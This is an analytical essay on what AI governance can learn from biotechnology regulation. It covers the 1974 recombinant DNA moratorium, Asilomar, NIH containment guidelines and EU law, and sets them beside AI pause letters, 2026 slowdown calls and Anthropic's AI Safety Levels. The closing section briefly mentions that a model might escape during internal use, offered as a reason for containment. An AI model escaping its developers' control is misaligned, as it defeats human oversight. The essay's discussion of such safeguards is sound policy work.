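# What AI governance can take from decades of contested biotechnology regulation

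## What is being compared, and when does a lesson carry over?

Biotechnology is the use of living cells and organisms to make products or treat people. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and since then governments and scientists have tried to govern the field with voluntary pauses, bans, licences, laboratory safety rules and public inquiries. People now propose many of the same measures for artificial intelligence (AI), often citing biotechnology as a precedent. Most of these precedents come from three branches of the field: genetically modified organisms (GMOs), mainly crops; germline editing, which changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in ways that descendants can inherit; and assisted reproduction, or medical help to conceive.

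### The three branches of biotechnology

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that stores a cell's hereditary information. Most of the genes that matter here contain the instructions for making a protein. To put a foreign gene into a bacterium, a biologist uses one enzyme to cut the gene out of its original DNA and another to join it into a small ring of DNA, then lets the bacterium take up the ring. The bacterium copies this joined molecule, called recombinant DNA, whenever it divides.

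Modifying crops takes more steps. Plant scientists load the gene into a soil bacterium that naturally passes DNA to plants, or shoot DNA-coated metal particles into plant tissue, and then grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene. The results include maize that makes its own insecticide and soybeans that survive a weedkiller. These plants pass on the new gene through their seed and pollen, so it remains in the seed a farmer saves and can spread to a neighbour's field.

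Editing alters DNA that is already in the cell. CRISPR-Cas9, the tool that made editing cheap, dates from 2012 and 2013. It pairs a protein that cuts DNA with a short guide molecule that matches the chosen target. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a small error that disables the gene. If the biologist supplies a template, the cell may copy in a new sequence instead. Edits to a patient's blood cells are not inherited, but an edit to an early embryo can reach every cell of the future person, including the eggs or sperm, and so can pass to later generations. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Two of the biologists who confronted him recount in Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025) that he targeted a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

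He could not have done this without in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the main form of assisted reproduction. In IVF, doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, collect the eggs, combine them with sperm in a dish, grow the embryos for a few days and place one or more in the womb. Many infertile couples have children this way. While an embryo is in the laboratory, a specialist can also freeze it, donate it, or test or edit its genes. A government that supervises fertility clinics therefore also supervises the place where germline editing would in practice have to happen.

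### Frontier AI and the proposals to govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Every connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing, writing in Jamieson and colleagues' volume, gives the example of a network trained to label pictures. Given a new picture of a cat, it might return "cat" with a probability of 0.95 and "tiger" with 0.01. A language model similarly assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment. Its developers do not write its abilities in by hand, and they often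 learn what it can do only by testing it.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each word fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which means thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. The finished weights, at two bytes each, fill only about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. If the developer publishes them as open weights, anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

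Several proposals for frontier AI have close counterparts in biotechnology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Other proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Under licensing, a company would need a regulator's approval before it trained or released a powerful model. Compute thresholds would apply duties to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. A company that publishes a safety framework commits to test for certain dangerous abilities and to respond in stated ways if it finds them. In public deliberation, ordinary citizens, often drawn by lot, would hear evidence and advise on the rules.

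| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Biologists call for a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments |
| 1975–76 | The Asilomar conference agrees terms for resuming; US federal guidelines follow |
| 1978 | The first IVF baby is born in England |
| 1990 | Britain passes a law to license fertility clinics and embryo research |
| 1994–96 | The first genetically modified food goes on sale in the United States; large-scale planting of modified crops begins |
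| 1998–2004 | The European Union approves no new modified crops |
| 2012–13 | CRISPR-Cas9 makes gene editing cheap and precise |
| 2018 | He Jiankui announces the birth of gene-edited twins |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | FLI calls for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems |
| 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | FLI publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence |
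| 2026 | A California law begins to require safety frameworks from large AI developers |

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

An argument by analogy starts from accepted similarities between two systems and infers a further one. The inference can be strong or weak but never certain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes. Social policy has long faced the practical question of what makes such an inference strong. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright separates three claims that policymakers tend to conflate: that a measure works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. Even with good evidence that a measure works somewhere, it can remain very uncertain whether it will work for us.

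Her main case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined food for poor families with lessons for mothers on feeding their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the design. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as outside them, even though carers there knew more about nutrition. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, attribute the difference to who decided how food was shared at home. In Tamil Nadu it was the mother, but in Bangladesh it was the mother-in-law, who had not taken the lessons.

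Cartwright puts the general point in an equation:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)·X(u) + W(u)

Here Y is the outcome for a person or place u, X is the policy, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is a baseline. The important term, b, stands for all the supporting factors without which the policy does nothing, such as a mother who controls the food. A good trial can show that b was above zero on average among its participants, but it gives no information about b anywhere else. Where b is zero, the policy has no effect, however well officials carry it out.

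She adds three more requirements. The same causal principle must hold in both places, the chain from cause to effect must be unbroken, and the policy must be described at the right level of abstraction. "Give food to the mother" failed in Bangladesh, but "give food and lessons to whoever runs the household" might have worked. The last requirement is easy to miss in technology policy. "Scientists should hold a conference" copies the visible form of a precedent that may have worked for another reason, for instance because everyone able to do the experiments belonged to one small profession.

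Six supporting factors are worth checking each time a lesson about rules on a risky technology might carry over. Several overlap with the traits that Vermeer (2024) used to compare AI with four older technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, an American research organisation.

Agreement on the risk comes first, because people who share a fear will restrain themselves with little policing, while people who think the danger is imaginary will look for a way round the rule. The number of actors also matters, because each additional laboratory, company or country may refuse, and the others must trust it. Money makes it harder both to agree on the risk and to keep the number of actors small. A researcher who pauses for a year may lose a publication, but a company may lose its market and its investors, so it gives up far more by complying with the same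 request.

Control also depends on whether there is a physical thing to regulate. An inspector can visit a clinic, seize a shipment of seed or count the chips in a data centre, but can do much less when the dangerous item is knowledge or a file. A late or mistaken rule does more harm when its results are hard to reverse. Regulators can withdraw a drug from pharmacies, but not an inherited gene from a child or a set of open weights from the internet. Finally, a rule depends entirely on goodwill if nobody can detect violations. The organisers of the 2018 summit on genome editing had invited He Jiankui to speak, yet they learned of the edited twins only when they arrived in Hong Kong, after the birth.

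No tool needs all six conditions equally. A voluntary pause depends on the parties being few and in agreement. Licensing can work despite considerable disagreement if the regulator has a place to inspect and a penalty to impose. An unmet condition therefore counts against a proposal only to the extent that the proposed tool depends on it.

### A worked example: the DNA pause and AI

Consider the argument that the pause worked for DNA, so it will work for AI. Biologists did largely observe the 1974 moratorium, and research resumed under safety rules after the Asilomar conference. To reach a conclusion about AI from there, the argument needs at least four premises:

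1. The moratorium caused the good outcome and did not merely come before it.
2. That outcome is the same kind of thing that people want from an AI pause.
3. An AI pause would work by the same mechanism.
4. The factors that supported the mechanism in 1974 are present for AI.

Historical evidence cannot fully establish the first premise, because nobody can rerun the 1970s without the moratorium and there is only one such decade to observe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the same two difficulties in work that draws lessons for AI from the atomic bomb. The second premise depends on the purpose of the pause. The biologists wanted time to assess fairly specific hazards, such as bacteria that might spread cancer genes, whereas a pause meant to last until someone can guarantee control of a superintelligent system has a much more distant goal.

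The third premise holds for some pauses and fails for others. In 1974 researchers stopped because respected colleagues asked them to. If governments imposed an AI pause by treaty and sent inspectors, the mechanism would be so different that the DNA case would be little evidence for or against it. For a voluntary pause the mechanism is the same, so the argument depends on the fourth premise. Vermeer finds that recombinant DNA researchers were a relatively small community that broadly agreed on the risks, and that AI has no comparable consensus. The argument therefore fails as it stands. Its defenders would have to show that agreement is forming, or name something else that could make a voluntary pause work.

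In one respect, an AI pause would start with an advantage that the biologists lacked in 1974. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser point out in Jamieson and colleagues' volume that gene splicing then needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary university buildings. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre.

Arguments from failure need the same treatment. The argument that a ban on superintelligence is useless because bans on editing did not stop He Jiankui assumes that whatever let He evade those bans would also let an AI company evade this one. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works on the nuclear comparison, argues that an analogy can be useful even between very different technologies, because it can help people see a mistake to avoid or take more options seriously. That is a fair defence of studying precedents, but it is a weaker claim than saying that a particular institution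 would succeed a second time.

### Who picks the precedent, and what counts as success

Even a careful test can mislead if someone has chosen the cases to suit the answer. A writer who trusts scientists to govern themselves will cite Asilomar. One who fears overregulation will cite Europe's treatment of modified crops, and an advocate of licensing will cite British fertility clinics. All three precedents are real, but each writer has left out the other two. Mumford argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that leaders have done the same in foreign policy, increasingly picking analogies for their ideological use since the start of the "War on Terror".

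The choice of analogy can affect which policies people favour. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which collects 55 analogies for AI, cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast leaned more towards law and order, and those who read about a virus gave more weight to public-health-style measures, though a majority in both groups still favoured law and order. Comparisons with genetically modified organisms, along with asbestos, influenced the early debate about nanotechnology.

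The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA shows that a precedent can become more popular than the evidence for it justifies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, published a study of it by Katja Grace. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the study was meant to check whether the familiar story of scientists heading off a danger was true. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI principles at Asilomar in 2017. Blue and Hogan (2024) object that FLI took over problematic aspects of the original conference along with its prestige; like the original, the 2017 conference was by invitation only.

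Part of the dispute is about what "success" means, since it can refer to safety, the freedom to do research or public trust. The 1974 moratorium looks good on safety because no epidemic came out of a gene-splicing laboratory, although the record would look the same if the danger had been small all along. For research freedom, the relevant facts are that the work soon resumed and an industry grew from it. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit public trust largely to what happened after Asilomar, when residents and officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other American cities held open hearings and wrote their own rules. A policy can also do well by one standard and badly by another, as when a strict rule reassures the public but drives researchers abroad.

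A partial remedy comes from the scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who wanted officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they presumed, and then to list similarities and differences whenever an analogy came up. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the exercise as a way to slow the rush to act. It works better when officials add a second and a third precedent, at least one of them a failure, and decide how to measure success before they look at the results.

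## Why did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA hold, and could an AI pause?

The pause grew out of an experiment that one laboratory gave up voluntarily. In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, described her next experiment to a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that an escaped strain might spread a cancer gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz dropped the plan and Berg suspended the work that winter.

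A scientist who held back alone could lose credit to others who went ahead. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA, but she sterilised the virus hybrids she had made and never tried them in bacteria. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), worked with plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and so did not share the worry about tumour viruses. They used the new method to clone genes in 1973 and became the legal inventors of the technology.

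### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. The scientists voted overwhelmingly to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to make the request public. The academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. By then laboratories were asking for the new plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the requests came from scientists who planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked".

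The committee's letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, by means of new plasmids.
- Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

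The signatories asked only that researchers carefully weigh plans for a third, much larger group of experiments, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also called for an international meeting early the next year and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait. Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signatories.

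Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", and other histories agree. A secret breach is possible, since much of the testimony comes from organisers such as Berg and nobody policed the laboratories. But it would have brought little reward, because academic biologists gain from experiments mainly by publishing them, and publication would have exposed the breach.

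The pause also had to hold abroad, where some scientists suspected a trick. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, reported talk that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their first results while a moratorium kept everyone else out. Berg responded by bringing Europeans into the planning, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows. He wrote that he "desperately" needed them on the organising committee, because foreigners had to help write the recommendations if the conference was to count as international. The British biologist Sydney Brenner joined, European governments helped pay for travel, and almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States.

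### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 people, including a few lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how the work should resume. The main principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. The statement sets out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

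The participants also realised at the meeting that they could design bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Biologists could then use these bacteria as hosts for many of the experiments whose safety was in doubt, which gave the participants an option they could agree on besides stopping or carrying on as before.

The agreement was less harmonious than its reputation suggests. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the talk frightened the audience and pushed it towards making recommendations the next day. Because the organisers expected no consensus, they had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly supported the document. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed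 his mind, voted against it, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen later complained that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so.

The pause had lasted seven months. NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

### Why biologists complied

Grace interviewed Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore and the geneticist George Church, among others, and collected explanations from participants and observers. One is that the group was small and eminent. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus was easier because the field was small. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky wrote that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". A young researcher who ignored the letter would have offended the people who reviewed papers and filled jobs.

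NIH funding explains less about why the pause held than it might seem to. Grace points out that scientists observed the moratorium even though nobody enforced it. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the later guidelines, but during the moratorium scientists could at most foresee that their main funder would side with the committee.

Fear of outside control probably mattered more. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Alexander Capron, a legal scholar, as saying that lawyers told the scientists in 1975 that if they did not take the lead in being careful, less informed and less sympathetic people would step in. Berg later wrote, as *Trust in Science* notes, that the researchers had feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions". So the pause was voluntary, but the people who accepted it expected something worse if they refused.

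The pause was also easy to comply with. Grace reports that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it. Most research with the new method could continue, biologists could tell from the description whether an experiment was on the list, and the pause was likely to end with the conference, which was due within months.

Some money was already at stake during the pause, more than is usually claimed. Stanford filed a patent application on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise the work led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. But no company yet had a product on sale or investors waiting for one. Commercial pressure rose quickly afterwards. Yi describes a race to clone the insulin gene in which a UCSF team broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar. Grace reports that companies followed the guidelines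 more strictly than most universities did, because they had good reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety. The two accounts are consistent if the race to finish first made compliance harder more than the pursuit of profit did. A company can buy an expensive safety cabinet, but a pause is purely a delay, which a team that must finish first cannot easily accept.

The compliance of 1974 is therefore good evidence about a short, narrow pause, but much weaker evidence about a long one. Grace asks whether the biologists would have stopped for years if the danger had looked worse, and finds no clear answer, because many wanted to get on with their experiments and some held that nobody should ever restrain science. The biologists also tended to think other people's experiments were the risky ones. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been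 at stake.

It is also uncertain whether the precautions would have been enough. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that safety measures halve the chance of an outbreak. These measures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

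Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of two of the main public fears, that the technique would be used to alter human beings and that it would be used in weapons. The participants were mostly molecular biologists, and critics complained that the organisers had left out relevant experts in health and the environment. Mertz, whose experiment had started the argument, had by then left the field. She thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit.

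Scholars of science and democracy have developed this into a wider objection. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) takes its title from the historian Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the people who stand to profit from a technology should not be the only ones to shape it, and that the public should help decide what it is for. On this view, scientists at Asilomar turned a question about the technology's purpose into one about laboratory safety, which only they could answer, and the public only learned the result. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, have proposed a global body to bring a wider range of opinion into decisions on gene editing.

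Berg and Baltimore reply that agreement was possible because the question was narrow. Biologists with different politics could still compare the odds that a bacterium would survive in the gut. When others tried a similar process for stem-cell research, it failed, and both men say this was because the dispute was not mainly scientific.

They are probably right about how the participants reached agreement, but the questions the participants had set aside remained. In 2000 many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials, and Blue and Hogan report that this group considered the old model out of date. Opinion had polarised, commercial interests had created conflicts of interest, and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not settle people's ethical and economic objections.

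A larger anniversary meeting, called the Spirit of Asilomar, took place at the same site in February 2025. Its working groups issued separate appeals, but the meeting did not produce a single set of rules like the one participants voted on in 1975. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise it, told Michigan Public that he kept hearing echoes of 1975. He said that the technologies change but the ways people reason about them are "very familiar".

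### AI's own Asilomar, and a letter that stopped nobody

AI researchers borrowed the idea of an Asilomar conference before they borrowed the idea of a pause. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues. One principle is that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. For example, the signatories promise "constructive and healthy" exchange with policymakers without explaining what "healthy" means.

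Blue and Hogan also point out that AI reversed the order of events. The biologists stopped first and then met to agree on the terms for starting again, whereas in AI the principles came in 2017 and the call for a pause in 2023. The order matters because laboratories were waiting for the outcome of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which gave the participants a strong reason to settle on rules precise enough to use. The 2017 participants lacked that reason, since nobody's work depended on what they decided.

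FLI's March 2023 letter called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 so that laboratories and outside experts could develop shared safety protocols. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but the companies kept training. Vermeer observes that even many of its authors and signatories ignored it. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company within months.

The letter lacked several advantages that the biologists had. Its signatories did not control the main laboratories, and there was no agreed measure of how "powerful" a system is, so a company could not tell whether its next model was covered. Even people worried about AI disagreed about the danger. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers responded within days that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies' responsibility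 for present harms.

Vermeer's explanation is the lack of agreement on risk, which he bases on a comparison of genetic engineering with three other technologies. Governments could cooperate on nuclear weapons because they all feared nuclear war, and because inspectors could track the materials. The early internet seemed to pose little danger, so governments mostly left its rules to the people who built it. Encryption, the scrambling of messages to keep them secret, is a less clear case. In 1979 the US National Security Agency opened talks with academics, who later agreed to a limited security review of their research. Over the next two decades banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, the agreement broke down, and the government gave up most of its export controls.

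From these cases he concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks. He says a serious incident might change this, but even then a pause might depend on trusted organisations that could turn shared concern into rules. The history of encryption also suggests that an agreement can weaken as the business around a technology grows.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

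Opinion inside the AI industry has moved a long way since Vermeer published in 2024. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In October the public radio programme *Here & Now* discussed the comparison with the gene scientists in a segment that KASU lists as *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026).

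These events weaken two differences that Grace found in 2015 between the two cases. Eminent biologists had led the effort on recombinant DNA risks, while AI researchers seldom led efforts on AI risk. The biologists were also concerned with experiments they could do the following week, while most work on AI risk concerned problems at least 15 years away. In 2026 the heads of the laboratories were warning about models they were already building.

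Yet no joint pause followed. In early December leaders of several large AI companies were still calling for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). One reading is that Vermeer's condition remains unmet, since a pause needs the cooperation of more people than the chief executives. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports a split over a coordinated slowdown. President Trump has pushed back, and the White House adviser David Sacks calls the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture, meaning that companies would bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks's charge resembles the European suspicion of a "closed shop" in 1974. Berg could answer that suspicion by giving Europeans a share in writing the rules. Companies have a harder time doing the same for competitors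 who think the rules are meant to keep them out.

The other reading is that agreement on the risk was never enough by itself. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name domestic competition, competition with China and the pursuit of profit as obstacles that remain even when the leaders agree. Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for what could be record stock-market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a company can train a model in private and use it for its own work, whereas a biologist who broke the moratorium had to publish to benefit.

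Both readings are partly true, but the second explains more about the companies themselves. Each could slow down without anyone's permission, but it would then be in the position of Berg's laboratory in 1972, which had put a method aside while others used it. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own in certain circumstances, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. Critics cited that decision against it in a statement covered by The Next Web in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026).

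The obvious remedy is to stop together, as the biologists did, but companies face a legal problem that university scientists did not. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit supply, because customers lose when rivals stop competing. In September 2026 paying chatbot users brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development and so may have harmed subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, and public statements in favour of slowing down may not amount to an agreement. Still, company lawyers now have a reason to keep executives from discussing dates and limits with rivals, and a voluntary pause could hardly work without such talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver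 to allow them.

His wider plan relies less on goodwill. It combines compulsory risk assessments and independent audits with a short pause before each new model helps to build the next one.

| | Biologists' letter, 1974 | FLI letter, 2023 | Amodei's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Use of a new model to develop the next |
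| For how long | Until scientists had assessed the hazards, with a meeting due early in 1975 | At least six months | 60 to 90 days |
| Who enforces it | Nobody, apart from colleagues | Nobody, though the letter urged governments to step in if companies refused | Government, with power to block training or releases |
| Outcome | Observed for seven months | Ignored | Still a proposal in December 2026 |

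The plan is closer to the 1974 letter than FLI's was because it covers one particular step in development and has a fixed end, so a company would know roughly what compliance would cost. Auditors would also use the waiting time to examine the model. But 60 to 90 days help only if the auditors can reach a judgement in that time. The biologists had an advantage here too, because they could fall back on known methods of containment and found a new one during the meeting.

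A legal requirement would deal with the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a pact with their rivals. It would also protect a careful company from losing ground to a careless one in the same country. It would not bind laboratories in other countries, and the biologists' success with foreign colleagues offers little guidance there, since Berg was asking individual scientists to wait a few months, whereas an international AI pause would require governments to give up a lead.

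## What did rules for genetic work inside the laboratory achieve, and what is the AI equivalent?

American biologists resumed gene splicing under rules for laboratory work, years before anyone had a gene-spliced product to sell. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference and agreed on draft guidelines in December 1975. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, put the draft to a public meeting, sent the committee a list of questions and issued the final guidelines in June 1976. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), Talbot, then deputy director of one of the NIH institutes, gives an insider's account of what followed.

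### Sorting experiments by hazard

A biologist planning an experiment had to check that it was not on a short list of prohibited ones. For everything else the guidelines set two levels of containment, one for the room and one for the organism. The room levels ran from P1 to P4:

- P1 was the standard of an ordinary hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients.
- P2 added ventilated safety cabinets for certain operations.
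- P3 kept air flowing inward through the whole laboratory, as if it were one giant hood.
- P4 confined every experiment to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them.

The organism levels applied to the bacterium that received the foreign DNA. EK1 meant K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, used with certain approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, biologists weakened the strain further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory or sensitive to sunlight and bile. They had to send NIH data on how well the weakened strain survived, and the advisory committee had to approve the strain.

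A weaker organism could make up for a less secure room. To clone DNA from primates, for instance, a laboratory needed either a P4 room with an EK2 host or a P3 room with an EK3 host.

Each university also had an institutional biosafety committee, which reviewed certain experiments before they began. Some experiments needed NIH's approval as well. The national committee started with 14 members, all scientists, and soon, at its own suggestion, added a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. From then on, every local committee needed two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

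### A rule backed by grant money

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, so the first version bound only research that NIH funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded, but the threat of losing a grant did not affect companies that financed their own research.

In 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to close this gap. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they disagreed so much about the details that no bill reached the floor of either chamber. New York State, Maryland, and several towns, including Cambridge and Berkeley, made the guidelines compulsory within their borders.

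Everywhere else, NIH relied on companies to volunteer. From 1980, a firm could register its biosafety committee and submit experiments for review, and NIH promised to protect its trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees. Firms also sought the special approval that the guidelines required for growing certain modified bacteria in volumes above 10 litres, so that they could make human insulin and growth hormone. That is a respectable record for a voluntary scheme, although 51 is hard to interpret without knowing how many firms stayed out. The companies also had reason to fear that Congress would try again to legislate.

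### How evidence loosened the rules

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH then took 18 months to revise its guidelines, during which it published drafts, mailed one to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones.

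The revision also made later changes easier. Anyone could now propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated and voted in public, and an NIH official made the final decision. Over the next few years NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, almost always to relax them. It also paid for experiments to measure the remaining risks.

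Talbot reports that after ten years and millions of cloned molecules nobody had demonstrated any hazard, and he concludes that scientists had overestimated the danger. If he is right, containment cannot have prevented much harm from recombinant DNA itself. There is stronger evidence that the rules improved everyday laboratory practice. Scientists from other fields had been moving into this work without established safety habits, and Grace reports that both Paul Berg and George Church count better physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results. The guidelines also allowed research to continue while scientists gathered evidence about the risks.

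Rules do not always loosen in this way. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth argue in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* that, for crops and livestock, the same early framework grew into a slow and expensive approval process despite a long record of safety.

### Europe's separate law for contained use

In 1990 the European Community passed two laws on genetic modification. One covered deliberate release, meaning field trials and products for sale. The other covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work behind barriers in a laboratory or factory.

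Under the revised contained-use law, whoever runs the work must assess its risk and place it in one of four classes, from negligible to high. They must notify the national authority before first using a building for such work. After that, work in the lowest class can go ahead, but work in the top two classes needs the authority's consent. Inspectors check compliance, and there must be an emergency plan wherever a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside.

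This law binds both companies and universities because it does not depend on grants. It also covers organisms that nobody intends to sell, such as modified bacteria that a firm grows in a sealed tank to make an enzyme.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, the company Anthropic (2023) made the most direct attempt to bring this system to AI by publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, a four-step scale for handling dangerous microbes that closely resembles P1 to P4.

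| Level in 2023 | Kind of model | Security for the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting problems |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | Protection against thieves other than states, and high costs for states | No release until intensive expert testing finds no risk of catastrophe |
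| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Besides the graded scale, Anthropic borrowed the idea that something dangerous needs containment even if nobody releases it. Someone might steal a model's weights, or the model might escape during internal use. The company therefore promised to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for the containment measures in place.

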